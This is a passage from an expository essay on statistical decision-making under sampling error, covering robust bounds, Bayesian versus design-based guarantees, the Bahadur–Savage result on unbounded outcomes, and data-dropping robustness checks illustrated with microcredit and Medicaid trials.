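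Hoeffding's bound gives the same number, but only for a payoff chosen before the draw. The set simultaneously covers every payoff that changes by at most one unit per unit of outcome, so the analyst does not need to know in advance what the policymaker cares about. If the set also has to cover many characteristics, keeping it small takes a much larger sample, because the Wasserstein distance then shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

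A smaller set can be enough for a single average, even if it does not contain the population. Let the analyst change the weight of each person in the sample from 1 to 1 + h, where h averages zero and the average of h² is at most r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest weighted average is

sample average − √r × standard deviation.

If r = 1.645²/n, this is the usual one-sided 95% bound. For 1,000 people with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, r is 0.0027 and the bound is 0.284.

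Both calculations require independent draws from the target distribution, and the second also requires a sample large enough for the central limit theorem. Reweighting can't add people missing from the sample, so it can't reveal a rare harm that the sample missed.

Analysts often choose the radius by cross-validation instead, fitting the decision on part of the sample and checking it on the rest. This can help with noise, but it cannot show how the sample differs from the target, because both parts come from the same sample.

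### Recommendations in place of explanations

Yang and colleagues suggest a way around Theorems 4 and 5. The decision maker has only finitely many actions, so someone who knows the true model could tell them which action is best. The decision maker would then be as well off as if they understood the true model, without having to compare all the models that fit an explanation.

Yang and colleagues' recommender does not solve the problem of sampling error, because it takes the whole true model as input, and an analyst with only a sample does not have that model. The nearest substitute is a certified decision, a recommendation with a limit on how bad it can be.

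The right recommendation also depends on who receives it. Suppose the interval for the benefit again runs from −0.05 to 0.25, and two districts face different costs. Where the treatment costs 0.02, the net benefit lies between −0.07 and 0.23, so treating has the smaller maximum regret. Where it costs 0.15, the net benefit lies between −0.20 and 0.10, so not treating has the smaller maximum regret. No single recommendation is right for both districts, and the analyst can't tailor the advice if they keep their costs private.

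Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite evidence that people in criminal justice, medicine and finance often override models' recommendations. People may do so because they have information the model lacks or because they distrust it, so the evidence does not show how often they were right.

Both districts can reach the right decision from the interval itself. Andrews and Chen give this as a reason to report confidence sets, because people with different aims, including aims the analyst doesn't know, can each work out their own certificate.

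The analyst still has to report the error in a usable form, and a standard regression table may not be enough. Suppose 100 people are spread evenly over x from 0 to 1, the true relationship is a straight line, and noise moves each outcome up or down by 0.1. The standard error is about 0.020 for the intercept and 0.035 for the slope, but 0.010 for the average of the line, because errors in the intercept and slope partly cancel. A reader who sees only the 95% intervals for the intercept and slope, and guards against the worst combination, has to allow ±0.073 for the average, although ±0.020 would be enough. The analyst can avoid this by reporting an interval for the average, or the covariance between the two coefficients.

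### When the size of the set is a guess

An analyst can sometimes use records to bound the distance between the sampling distribution and the target. If the analyst draws people at random from a register, and a census shows that 1% of the population is not on it, the total variation distance between the register and the population is at most 0.01. This bound supports the allowance of 0.02 for outcomes between −1 and 1.

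Manski and Tetenov make a similar allowance for people a trial could not have included. If these people are a known share κ of the target and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, they add at most κ to the regret, however large the trial is. With 1,840 subjects on each of two treatments and 10% of the target out of reach, the bound on expected regret rises from 0.01 to 0.109. Trials usually admit only people who meet certain criteria and agree to take part. If that leaves out 60% of the target, the bound exceeds 0.6 and is of little use. The analyst can get a smaller bound only by assuming that the people left out resemble the participants to some degree, and the trial contains no evidence about that.

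An analyst without such evidence can report how large a difference between sample and target the decision can withstand. Suppose outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the average for 1,000 randomly drawn people is 0.3, and the untreated outcome is 0.2. After subtracting a margin of 0.086 for sampling error, the policymaker can tolerate a total variation distance of only 0.007. With 10,000 people the limit is 0.036, and it cannot exceed 0.05 however large the sample is.

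Andrews and Chen do something similar for Creating Moves to Opportunity, an experiment in Seattle that helped low-income families with housing vouchers move to neighbourhoods with high estimated upward mobility for children. Two earlier analyses seemed to conflict. One found that the recommended neighbourhoods were better on average than those where voucher holders lived, but the other could not place any of the 397 neighbourhoods in the true top third with confidence.

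Andrews and Chen trace the disagreement to different assumptions about where families move. They allow for families moving to the worst of the recommended neighbourhoods, but assume that the families spread over at least a given share of the list. If the families start from where voucher holders lived, they can certify a gain at the 95% level when that share is at least 0.45. If families spread evenly over the whole list, the certified gain is 4.0 percentiles in the adult income ranking. If the families might also come from the best of the neighbourhoods that were not recommended, the share has to be at least 0.8.

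In the experiment, the families moved to 46 of the 132 recommended neighbourhoods, a share of about 0.35, at which the certificate is slightly negative. The programme may still have succeeded, because the calculation assumes the least favourable choices that such a spread allows. Standard errors account for noise in the neighbourhood estimates, but the required spread is an assumption about families. A city could have perfect estimates for every neighbourhood and still not know how widely the next group of families will spread out.

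## The Bayesian view, and whether a guarantee should hold for the sample in hand

For the families in Seattle, Andrews and Chen prepare for the least favourable pattern of moves. A Bayesian would instead assign each pattern a probability and choose the action with the highest average payoff. A decision maker can treat uncertainty about the true model the same way. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true models that represents their beliefs before they see the data. They then apply Bayes's theorem, multiplying each model's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that model and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior.

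Yang and colleagues mention a prior over true models only in passing, as one of the structural assumptions that reduced-form analysts avoid. But a decision maker with a prior can directly address the hidden functions behind their Theorem 3 by giving them very little probability.

### An unlimited harm with a finite expected loss

Suppose again that the sample average is 0.3, the untreated outcome is 0.2, and the true model may include a harm that the sample cannot show. Let D be the amount by which the true average falls below 0.3. D could be any size, so treating has no guaranteed minimum outcome.

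A policymaker might believe with probability 0.99 that D is zero. They divide the remaining 0.01 among the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and make each value a quarter as probable as the one before. The value 1 then has probability 0.0075, and the expected harm is

0.0075 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.015.

The expected average with treatment is 0.285, so the policymaker introduces the treatment. The expected regret is about 0.014, although the possible regret has no upper limit.

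The explanation is the same for every D, so the data don't change these probabilities, and the 0.015 comes entirely from the prior. A more pessimistic policymaker might make each value half as probable as the one before, instead of a quarter. Each value then adds 0.005 to the expected harm, so the sum is infinite and this policymaker rejects the treatment. We cannot tell from the data which prior is right. If D is actually 1, treating loses 0.9 regardless of the prior.

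Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, proves that if some estimator is accurate under every model in a class, then any prior on that class leads to a posterior that concentrates near the truth, except for a set of models whose prior probability shrinks to zero. With few unknowns, the exception hardly matters because similar priors agree on which models are improbable, but with very many unknowns they may disagree. Suppose one person believes that each of a million statements is true with probability 0.50, independently of the others, and another person believes the probability is 0.51. They almost agree about any single statement, but the first expects 500,000 to be true, give or take about 1,000, and the second expects 510,000 with the same margin, so each is practically certain that the other is wrong.

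### Cox's two instruments

A Bayesian who accepts this risk gets a posterior probability that applies to the one sample the policymaker has. A robust guarantee also applies to that sample. A design-based guarantee, such as Hoeffding's margin of 0.043 for 1,000 people, instead gives the probability, before the sample is drawn, that the estimate will fall within the margin.

An example from David Cox in 1958 shows why the difference matters. A coin toss decides which of two instruments the analyst uses. Suppose they are scales with normally distributed errors, and the standard deviation is 1 gram for the good scale and 10 grams for the poor one. Averaged over the coin toss, an interval of ±16.4 grams around the reading contains the true weight 95% of the time. It almost never misses the true weight on the good scale, but misses it 10% of the time on the poor one. The analyst knows which scale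 the coin selected, and 95% is not the interval's success rate on either scale.

Requiring 95% coverage only on average over the toss can reward bad reporting. An analyst who wants 95% on each scale separately reports ±1.96 grams on the good scale and ±19.6 grams on the poor one, an average margin of 10.8 grams. Reporting ±2.7 grams on the good scale and ±16.8 grams on the poor one still gives 95% overall and has the smallest possible average margin, 9.7 grams. That average is smaller because the intervals on the poor scale contain the true weight only 91% of the time.

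Most statisticians would condition on the scale, calculating the probability only over repetitions that use the same scale. Design-based analysts can also condition on the size of the treated group or the share of old people in the sample. It is harder to say how much to condition on. Every sample with a hundred recorded characteristics is unusual in some respect, and an analyst who conditions on everything about it has no randomness left for calculating a probability.

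Buehler (1977), in *On the Nonexistence of Relevant Subsets in Location Models*, uses a formal test of whether a reader could object to a stated confidence level. A set of possible data is a relevant subset if, for data in that set, the interval's success rate is above the stated level by some fixed amount for every true value, or below it by that amount for every true value. Readings from the poor scale are a relevant subset for the ±16.4 interval.

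Buehler proves that some intervals have no relevant subsets. In his setting, each observation is an unknown centre plus an error from a known distribution with a finite mean, and the analyst calculates the confidence level among samples with the same gaps between observations. This kind of assurance about the sample in hand requires knowing the distribution of errors, which Hoeffding's bound does not.

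Ritov points out that a Bayesian takes the same action whether they choose a rule in advance to minimise expected loss, averaged over both the prior and the possible samples, or wait for the sample and minimise expected loss under the posterior. The timing does affect how much the analyst's conduct matters, because a posterior stays the same whether the analyst planned the sample size or kept collecting data until the result looked good. Ritov is therefore surprised that people recommended Bayesian methods as a cure for the replication crisis in psychology, where collecting data until a result became significant was part of the problem.

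### Basu's elephants

Debabrata Basu took conditioning to its limit by arguing that the method of drawing a sample is irrelevant once the analyst knows who is in it and what their outcomes are. The data rule out every population that disagrees with the observed outcomes. The probability of drawing this sample is the same under all the others, because the analyst set it without knowing the outcomes, so it cancels out of Bayes's theorem.

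In his best-known illustration, from 1971, a circus owner plans to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, so they agree to select Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other elephants with probability 1/4,900. The draw selects Sambo. The usual design-based estimator divides his weight by his selection probability, so if he weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate for the whole herd is 4.04 tonnes. If the draw had selected Jumbo, at 6 tonnes, the estimate would have been 29,400 tonnes. The estimator is correct on average over all possible draws, but every individual draw gives an absurd estimate.

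A defender of random sampling can reply that the guarantee includes a margin of error as well as being correct on average. That margin grows with one divided by the smallest probability. Here that figure is 4,900, so the owner would have seen from an interval that the estimate was worthless.

The analyst can also use the owner's knowledge while still relying on the sampling design. The analyst predicts 4 tonnes for every elephant and applies the weighting only to the difference between the observed weight and the prediction. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate is 200 tonnes. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* includes a proof that an estimator of this type remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided each prediction comes from other people's data. The estimate would still be 10,000 tonnes if Jumbo were drawn, so the selection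 probabilities also have to be sensible.

Under Basu's argument, the owner needs a prior. The remaining populations differ in the weights of the 49 elephants that nobody weighed, and they all fit the data equally well. To estimate the herd's weight from Sambo's, the owner has to believe that the other elephants resemble Sambo on average.

A random draw can give a Bayesian good reason to hold such a prior belief, even if the randomisation drops out of the calculation afterwards. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) mentions a 1969 result by Ericson for the case in which everyone has a probability of 1/2 of being observed. In that case, a certain prior that treats people as interchangeable leads to a posterior that narrows at the same rate as the design-based interval.

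### When the known probabilities vary

The Nobel laureate in the title is the economist Christopher Sims, and he and his critics disagree about what happens when the probabilities are not all equal. Robins and Wasserman use a simplified version of an example by Robins and Ritov. Each person has a very long list of recorded characteristics x, perhaps 100,000 of them. The analyst tosses a biased coin to decide whether to observe the person's outcome, which is 0 or 1. The probability of observing it, π(x), is under the analyst's control. The unknown function θ(x) is the probability that the outcome is 1, and the analyst wants its population average. For each person, the probability of the data is

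- π(x)·θ(x) if the analyst observes a 1;
- π(x)·(1 − θ(x)) if the analyst observes a 0;
- 1 − π(x) if the analyst does not observe the outcome.

The factors π(x) and 1 − π(x) are known and do not depend on θ, so they cancel in Bayes's theorem. The posterior is therefore the same for every π, unless the prior for θ depends on π. But Robins and Ritov had proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent. Robins and Wasserman conclude that a Bayesian whose prior does not depend on π fails at a task that a simple weighted average performs well.

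The first of the two worlds with a billion bins, where the true average is 0.5, illustrates the failure. Out of 1,000 people, the analyst observes about 450 outcomes of 1 and 50 outcomes of 0. The 1s all come from bins where the chance of observing the outcome is 0.9, and the 0s all come from bins where it is 0.1. A Bayesian who treats the bins as interchangeable concludes that the average is about 0.90, give or take 0.03, whereas the weighted average is again 0.5.

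That split between the bins is a clear warning, but a Bayesian whose prior for θ is independent of π has to treat it as a coincidence.

Such a prior is often the natural one. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, imagine a university that uses everything it knows about its students to design a survey of their scholastic interests. A statistician wants to use the survey only to learn how many students are firstborn, and forms a prior before learning the sampling probabilities. When the university discloses these probabilities, the statistician has no reason to change any belief about who is firstborn.

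According to Robins and Wasserman, Sims proposes replacing each person's data with a single number z, which is the outcome divided by π(x) if the analyst observed the outcome and 0 otherwise. In the example with the bins, z is 1.11 for 450 people and 0 for the other 550, so it averages 0.5. A Bayesian model of these numbers gives nearly the same answer as the weighted average. Sims also points out that the trouble arises only because the prior allows θ to be so irregular. Robins and Wasserman answer that with 100,000 characteristics, θ would have to be extremely smooth for this to help, although they grant that Sims was discussing a version with fewer characteristics.

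They agree that replacing the data works, but find it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away. They use the term "frequentist pursuit" for manipulating a Bayesian analysis until it reproduces the design-based answer, and ask why anyone would bother. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) argues, in contrast, that even a fully committed subjective Bayesian can solve the problem.

A policymaker who needs one average has little reason to care whether the method that supplies it is truly Bayesian, and for that purpose Sims's reply succeeds. A more serious objection is that a prior designed for one question can spoil the answers to others. Ritov and colleagues construct a prior in which the chance of a 1 in each bin is centred on

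p = exp(τ/π) / (1 + exp(τ/π)),

where τ is a single unknown number. The value of τ that fits best makes the sum of (y − p)/π over the observed people equal to zero. The weighted predictions then match the weighted outcomes, so the estimated population average comes out close to the design-based one.

In the example with the bins, the best τ is 0, which makes p equal to 0.5 everywhere. This estimate is correct for the whole population, but it also applies to people with a probability of 0.9, and all 450 people observed in that group have an outcome of 1.

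### What an independent prior assumes

Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, criticises the independent prior on Bayesian grounds. He looks at what it implies about selection bias, the difference between the average outcome of the people the analyst observes and the average of everyone. In the notation above,

selection bias = covariance of θ and π / average of π.

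With the billion bins, the covariance is 0.2 and the average of π is 0.5, so the bias is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Now suppose a Bayesian believes that each bin's outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of π. Bins with a high π are then as likely to have an outcome of 0 as of 1, so over a billion bins the selection bias almost exactly cancels. Its prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.000013. A Bayesian who meant to express ignorance about every bin has therefore assumed, with near certainty, that the sample is representative.

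The same thing happens in models that analysts use. Linero considers a regression with P characteristics, in which independent priors describe how the characteristics affect a person's outcome and how they affect the person's treatment. Each set of effects is like a direction in P-dimensional space, and two random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. So the prior standard deviation of the selection bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√P, and increasing the number of characteristics from 10 to 1,000 makes it ten times smaller. But recording more characteristics does not change how the treated people differ from everyone else. For a common prior that favours smooth functions, the shrinkage is exponential in P.

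Linero shows that the data often cannot correct this when there are about as many characteristics as people, or more. He simulated studies of 200 people with 1,000 characteristics each. In two settings with selection bias, the independent prior's 95% intervals contained the true effect 12% and 0% of the time.

Linero's remedy is to add an unknown that measures how closely the effects on outcomes correspond to the effects on treatment. A policymaker who doesn't know how large the selection bias is can express that uncertainty by giving this unknown a wide prior. The intervals then contained the true value between 94% and 96% of the time. When there was no selection bias, allowing for it widened the intervals from 0.28 to 0.39 on average.

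This is a good answer to the charge of frequentist pursuit. The Bayesian lets θ depend on π because she thinks selection bias is possible, so nobody has to start from the design-based answer and work backwards. It also explains why the survey of students is persuasive. Being firstborn probably has little to do with how a university samples its students, so a prior that implies almost no selection bias is reasonable. The same prior would be a poor choice for a training programme whose staff favour applicants who are likely to find work.

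Independent priors do not always have this effect. Robins and Wasserman note that a Bayesian can be certain that θ and π rise together and still learn nothing about θ from π. For example, the Bayesian may already know that both rise with age. Linero finds that the problem is milder when the recorded characteristics are strongly correlated.

Selection bias in this sense is a sampling error, so a prior that confines it to a few hundred-thousandths is a linking assumption. A limit on steepness is one too, but an analyst has to state it, and a reader can ask whether the number is right. Readers may not think to question independence, because it looks like the absence of an assumption.

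Ritov describes a problem that even a careful analyst would miss. A researcher has data on one or two patients from every hospital in a country and wants to estimate the effect of one measurement on another. When the data include two patients from a hospital, subtracting one patient's data from the other's removes anything specific to that hospital. Hospitals with only one patient in the data tend to serve smaller populations. A Bayesian who believes that a hospital's size is unrelated to its quality will also use the single patients to learn how hospitals differ, and will get a more precise estimate. But if size and quality are slightly related, that estimate can be biased, unlike one that uses only the pairs.

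### One decision or many, and whose prior

Ritov and colleagues suggest trusting a prior's small errors to cancel when the prior describes a real physical process, because the law of large numbers makes the cancellation reasonable. If the prior expresses ignorance, or if the analyst chose it for mathematical convenience, the errors may add up instead.

An agency that evaluates hundreds of programmes can follow up earlier ones and count how many concealed a serious harm. If one in a hundred did, the 0.01 in the first example is a measured frequency. A design-based guarantee also has a concrete meaning for this agency, because over the years at most about 5% of its 95% intervals will miss the truth.

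Both approaches help less when a policymaker decides only once, about a programme unlike any before it. Cox's example is a reason not to rely on an average over samples that will never be drawn, especially if the sample in hand is visibly unrepresentative. But this policymaker also has no record against which to check a prior. A design-based guarantee at least rests on what the researchers did, which an outsider can inspect.

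The audience matters as much as the number of decisions. A policymaker who answers to nobody can act on their own prior, and if it is a good one, they will usually do better than by relying on the design alone. Ritov and colleagues confirm that when θ follows a simple smooth form and the prior reflects this, the Bayesian estimate is more accurate than the weighted average. But a legislature that has to approve the programme may not share the prior, in which case the policymaker's posterior gives it no reason to agree.

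An analyst can make such disagreements easier to settle by reporting which priors support the decision. In the first example, the expected harm is 1.5 times the probability that there is any hidden harm, so treating is better as long as that probability is below one in fifteen. A legislator who puts it at one in a hundred and another who puts it at one in twenty can both vote for the treatment. One who puts it at one in ten should vote against it on the same data, but all three at least know that they disagree about the probability of hidden harm.

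## Whether extreme outcomes can be ruled out

If outcomes lie between known limits, a large random sample mostly resolves legislators' disagreement about the probability of a hidden harm, because a harm too rare to appear in the sample has little effect on the average. Without known limits, an outcome can be too rare to appear in the sample but large enough to determine whether the treatment is worth introducing.

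### A gain that 99 samples in 100 miss

In any distribution of dollar outcomes, giving one person in 100,000 an extra $10 million raises the average by about $100. A random sample of 1,000 people includes none of the people who gain 99% of the time, and the data then look the same as they would have without the change.

Suppose an analyst promises that an interval based on 1,000 people will contain the true average at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. The promise must still hold if the distribution changes so that one person in 100,000 gains $10 million, which raises the average by $100. Nearly all samples from the changed distribution include nobody with that gain, so they could equally have come from the original one. The interval therefore has to include the higher average in about 95% of samples, even if nobody in them gains $10 million. The same argument applies to losses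 and to a gain of $10 trillion, which raises the average by $100 million. No finite interval is wide enough for every such case, so an analyst who keeps the promise must report an interval of infinite length about 95% of the time.

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general result. It applies to any family of possible distributions that meets three conditions:

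- Every distribution in the family has a finite mean.
- For every number, some distribution in the family has that number as its mean.
- A blend of any two distributions in the family also belongs to the family.

If a test of whether the mean is zero raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every distribution in the family with a zero mean, then it also detects a nonzero mean at most 5% of the time, however large that mean is. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) gives the corresponding result for confidence intervals: if an interval is certain to be finite under even one distribution in the family, its guaranteed coverage is zero.

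The family of all distributions with finite variance meets the three conditions, so the central limit theorem's usual requirement on outcomes isn't enough for a guarantee. For any one distribution, the normal approximation becomes accurate as the sample grows, but no sample size is large enough for every distribution in the family.

This problem is more serious than the one random sampling solved for bounded outcomes, where a critic who had to name the true model before the draw could expect most samples to expose it. When outcomes are unbounded, the critic can name the model first and still expect the sample to mislead 99 times in 100. Judging a decision rule by its expected regret doesn't help either. A rare and sufficiently large loss makes expected regret arbitrarily large for any rule that ever introduces the treatment, and a rare and sufficiently large gain does the same for a rule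 that never does.

### What each repair assumes

A known range removes the second condition, since outcomes between 0 and 1 can't have a mean of 100. Hoeffding's bound then applies, but it often gives a wider interval than necessary. Romano and Wolf construct an interval that keeps its coverage at every sample size and, as the sample grows, becomes as narrow as the usual normal interval. They also prove that no interval with guaranteed coverage can do better in large samples. When outcomes are uniformly distributed, a method T. W. Anderson proposed in 1967 needs nearly six times as many observations to match Romano and Wolf's interval.

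The normal interval has no guaranteed coverage even when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If one person in 20,000 has an outcome of 1 and everyone else has 0, about 95% of samples of 1,000 contain only zeros. The interval then shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true average of 0.00005. A policymaker who relied on it would still lose almost nothing, because such rare outcomes can't move the average far when no outcome can exceed 1.

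If the standard deviation has a known limit, σ, the mean can still be any number, but a blend of two distributions with distant means has a large standard deviation, so the third condition fails. People who make up a share p of the population can shift the average by at most σ√p. For one person in 100,000 that is about 0.003σ, so a group this rare can no longer shift the average much.

If each draw has variance at most σ², the average of n independent draws has variance at most σ²/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, it then misses the true average by t or more with probability at most σ²/(nt²). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives a margin of error of σ√(20/n), a little more than twice the margin from a normal approximation.

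Chebyshev's margin grows quickly if the analyst wants more confidence, for example to cover 100 averages at once. With 1,000 people and an allowed failure rate of 0.0005 for each average, it is 1.41σ. A median-of-means estimator brings this down to 0.5σ:

1. The analyst divides 992 of the people at random into 62 groups of 16 and averages each group. A group average has a standard deviation of at most σ/4, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within σ/2 of the truth at least three-quarters of the time.
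2. The analyst takes the median of the 62 group averages. It can miss by more than σ/2 only if at least 31 groups do, and Hoeffding's bound puts the probability of that at about 0.0004.

An extreme outcome spoils the average of one group, but it takes many spoiled groups to move the median.

The analyst can estimate the median outcome instead of the average. A gain of $10 million affects the median no more than a gain of $10,000 does, provided both are above the median. With 1,000 random draws, the range from the 469th to the 532nd smallest outcome contains the population median about 95% of the time, whatever the distribution.

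To compare the margins, suppose 1,000 randomly drawn people earn $1,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000. Half of them earn less than about $690, higher earnings become steadily rarer, and the top earner makes about $7,500.

| Assumption beyond random draws | Quantity estimated | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average | Infinite |
| The normal approximation is accurate | Average | ±$62 |
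| True standard deviation at most $1,000 | Average | ±$141 |
| True standard deviation at most $5,000 | Average | ±$707 |
| Earnings between $0 and $20,000 | Average | ±$859 |
| Earnings between $0 and $1 million | Average | ±$42,947 |
| None | Median | about ±$62 |

The margins for a known range come from Hoeffding's bound, and those for a known standard deviation from Chebyshev's inequality. The analyst can't determine from the sample which row to use. If one person in 100,000 earns $10 million, the true standard deviation is about $31,600, but 99% of samples would still have a standard deviation of about $1,000.

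The median has a narrow margin of error, but it doesn't determine total earnings. A government that taxes earnings needs the average, because multiplying the average by the number of people gives that total.

A policymaker who only needs to know that the average is high enough needs only a lower limit on outcomes, and earnings can't fall below zero. If the analyst decides in advance to count everything above $3,000 as $3,000, the capped earnings in this example average about $950, and the one-sided Hoeffding margin is $116. The true average is therefore at least $834 with 95% confidence, and any huge earnings that the sample missed could only raise it. That is enough to choose this option over an alternative known to bring in $700.

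### One household in 16,561

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, measure how few observations an analyst would have to drop to reverse a published conclusion. Checking every possible set is hopeless: 400 observations contain more than a billion sets of four, which would take 33 years at one regression per second. Their approximation needs only the original regression and some quick extra calculations:

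1. The analyst decides what counts as a reversal, such as a change of sign, and works out how far the estimate would have to move.
2. Every observation starts with a weight of 1. A computer calculates how fast the estimate changes as the weight of each one changes, which gives its influence score. In a regression, a point scores highly if it lies far from the line and also has an unusual input.
3. The analyst sorts the scores and adds up the largest ones in the relevant direction until the total is big enough.
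4. The analyst removes those observations and runs the regression again, to see whether the conclusion really changes.

They apply this to seven randomised trials of microcredit, which gave some communities or applicants better access to small loans. The estimate is the difference in average household business profit between the treated and untreated groups.

| Trial | Estimated effect (standard error) | Households dropped to change the sign | Households dropped for a significant effect of the opposite sign |
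|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 (1.17%) | 40 (3.35%) |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 (0.03%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 (0.09%) | 32 (0.47%) |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 (0.20%) | 30 (0.55%) |
| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |

None of the seven estimates was significant at the 5% level, so their fragile signs are not very surprising. The Mexican trial is still remarkable because it was the largest, with 16,561 households, yet the sign of its estimate depends on one of them. The trial found that access to credit lowered profits by $4.55 every two weeks, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power, but removing that household changes the estimate to a gain of $0.40.

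Dropping that household also cuts the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so the household accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance. If the two groups were about equal in size, its profit or loss must have been about $41,000 a fortnight from its group's average. If one household in 16,561 is like this in the population too, a random sample of the same size would include none of them about 37% of the time, and the analyst would have no sign that they existed.

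A more realistic model of profits doesn't remove the sensitivity. Meager designed one for these trials, with a cluster of households at zero profit and separate long-tailed distributions for gains and losses. Broderick and colleagues fitted a version of it to all seven trials together. Dropping 74 households, or 0.21% of the data, reversed the sign of the estimated effect on the size of gains, and dropping 31 reversed the sign for losses.

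Removing the largest values in advance does not guarantee that a result won't depend on a few observations. In a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash transfers to poor households, the researchers excluded households whose consumption was above a fixed limit. The programme's estimated effect on better-off neighbours was still no longer statistically significant after Broderick and colleagues dropped three more households. The estimated effect on the poor households themselves was much more robust. In the last period, changing its sign required dropping 697 households, or 6.6%.

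### Where the approximation fails

The influence score can miss the data point that matters most. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) simulate 1,000 points around a line with slope −1, then add one point at x = y = 1,000,000, which changes the fitted slope to almost +1. The distant point pulls the line so close to itself that its residual is nearly zero, so its influence score is tiny. The approximation therefore drops an ordinary point instead, and the slope's sign wrongly appears safe.

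Outliers can also mask one another's influence. In a second simulation, ten outliers lie close together, and removing any one of them barely moves the line because the other nine remain. The approximation again fails to find the set whose removal would reverse the slope.

A slower method got all of Huang and colleagues' tests right. It calculates the exact effect of removing each point, removes the one with the largest effect, refits the line and repeats. Huang and colleagues could make it fail only with artificial data. More recently, *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the most influential set of a given size exactly for certain simplified regression problems.

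These errors can only make a result look more stable than it is. If the analyst drops the suggested points and the conclusion changes, the result is fragile. If the search finds no such points, a better search might still find some. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) criticized the original approximation for this and looked for methods that could prove a result stable. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, present an efficient algorithm that can certify that dropping any set of points below a certain size would not overturn a regression's conclusion. They ran it on well-known economic datasets with hundreds of variables and tens of thousands of observations.

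Even such a proof covers only the people in the sample. In the 99 samples out of 100 that miss the $10 million gain, an audit would find nothing, and the estimated average would still be $100 too low. An audit can therefore reveal a problem with extreme outcomes but can't rule one out.

### Fragile estimates that are correct

According to Broderick and colleagues, a result that depends on a handful of people is not necessarily wrong. They advise researchers to be more careful about applying such results to somewhat different populations, not to discard them.

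Even when the model is correct and the data are ordinary, dropping a small share of the sample can reverse the conclusion if the effect is small relative to the noise. Suppose the sample contains 20,000 people and the influence scores are normally distributed. Dropping the 1% of people whose outcomes most support the conclusion then shifts the estimate by about 3.8 standard errors. An estimate 2.8 standard errors from zero is significant by the usual test, but dropping those 200 people would reverse it. Dropping 200 people at random would have hardly any effect. A larger sample doesn't help, because the standard error shrinks while dropping the most supportive 1% shifts the estimate by the same amount as before.

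The Oregon Medicaid experiment, in which a lottery gave some low-income adults access to public health insurance, seems to be a case of this kind. Most of its estimated health benefits were highly significant, but Broderick and colleagues could change the sign of most of them by dropping less than 1% of the sample. The outcomes were yes-or-no answers or numbers of days in the past month, so they had known limits and none could be as extreme as the Mexican household's.

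The influence of a single observation distinguishes the two cases better than the percentage of observations dropped. In the Mexican trial, removing one household moved the estimate by more than four-fifths of a standard error. With 8,000 people in each group and a yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" for half of them, removing one person moves the estimate by less than a hundredth of a standard error.

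*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether the most influential observations have more influence than ordinary sampling variation would produce. In a dataset on law students, removing 77 of 20,800 people reversed the sign of a coefficient, but their influence was not unusual under the test. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, removing one bird raised a slope from 0.011 to 0.219, and that bird's influence was excessive under the test. Someone may have entered its head and leg measurements in the wrong columns.

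The test is useful for finding errors like this, but a policymaker who needs a guarantee should be careful with a reassuring result. The analyst estimates from the sample how common extreme values are. If they are common, Konrad and Kuschnig's theory allows arbitrarily large influence, and the test may classify even an enormous outlier as ordinary variation. The estimate may then contain no mistake, but the next sample could include a household several times more extreme.

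Dropping a genuine outlier can also make the estimate worse. If the household in Mexico really gained or lost that much, it belongs in the average, because the population being estimated includes households like it.

### When a limit is a fact

The definition of an outcome often sets its limits. A test score lies between zero and full marks, and a patient either survives the year or doesn't. For outcomes like these, a policymaker can rely on Hoeffding's bound without assuming anything else about their distribution, as long as the draws are random.

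Contracts can also create limits. A lender who lends $500 can't lose more than $500 plus the cost of collecting it, even though the borrower's business could lose much more. An insurer that caps each claim knows the most it will have to pay on one, but the cap doesn't limit the damage to the policyholder. So whether a limit exists can depend on whose payoff the analyst is estimating.

For profits, losses and the costs of disasters, analysts usually hope that a limit holds without knowing that it does. The largest loss on record doesn't rule out a larger one. A survey form that can't record incomes above $100,000 limits the data, but people can still earn more. There is always some true limit, such as the value of everything a flood could destroy, but it may be too extreme to be useful. If an analyst knows only that earnings lie between $0 and $1 million, Hoeffding's bound requires a sample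 of about 480 million people for a margin of ±$62.

A policymaker can sometimes choose an outcome that has a limit, such as the share of households whose profits exceed a poverty line. If the policymaker cares about that share, the choice has a practical justification as well as a statistical one. Broderick and colleagues point out that a small rise in average profit could come from one person growing rich while everyone else is left destitute, which many people would call a failure. They contrast this with an agricultural trial, where total yield matters and a harvest from one giant plant would still be welcome. A microcredit programme that has to repay its investors is more like the agricultural trial, because it depends on total repayments.

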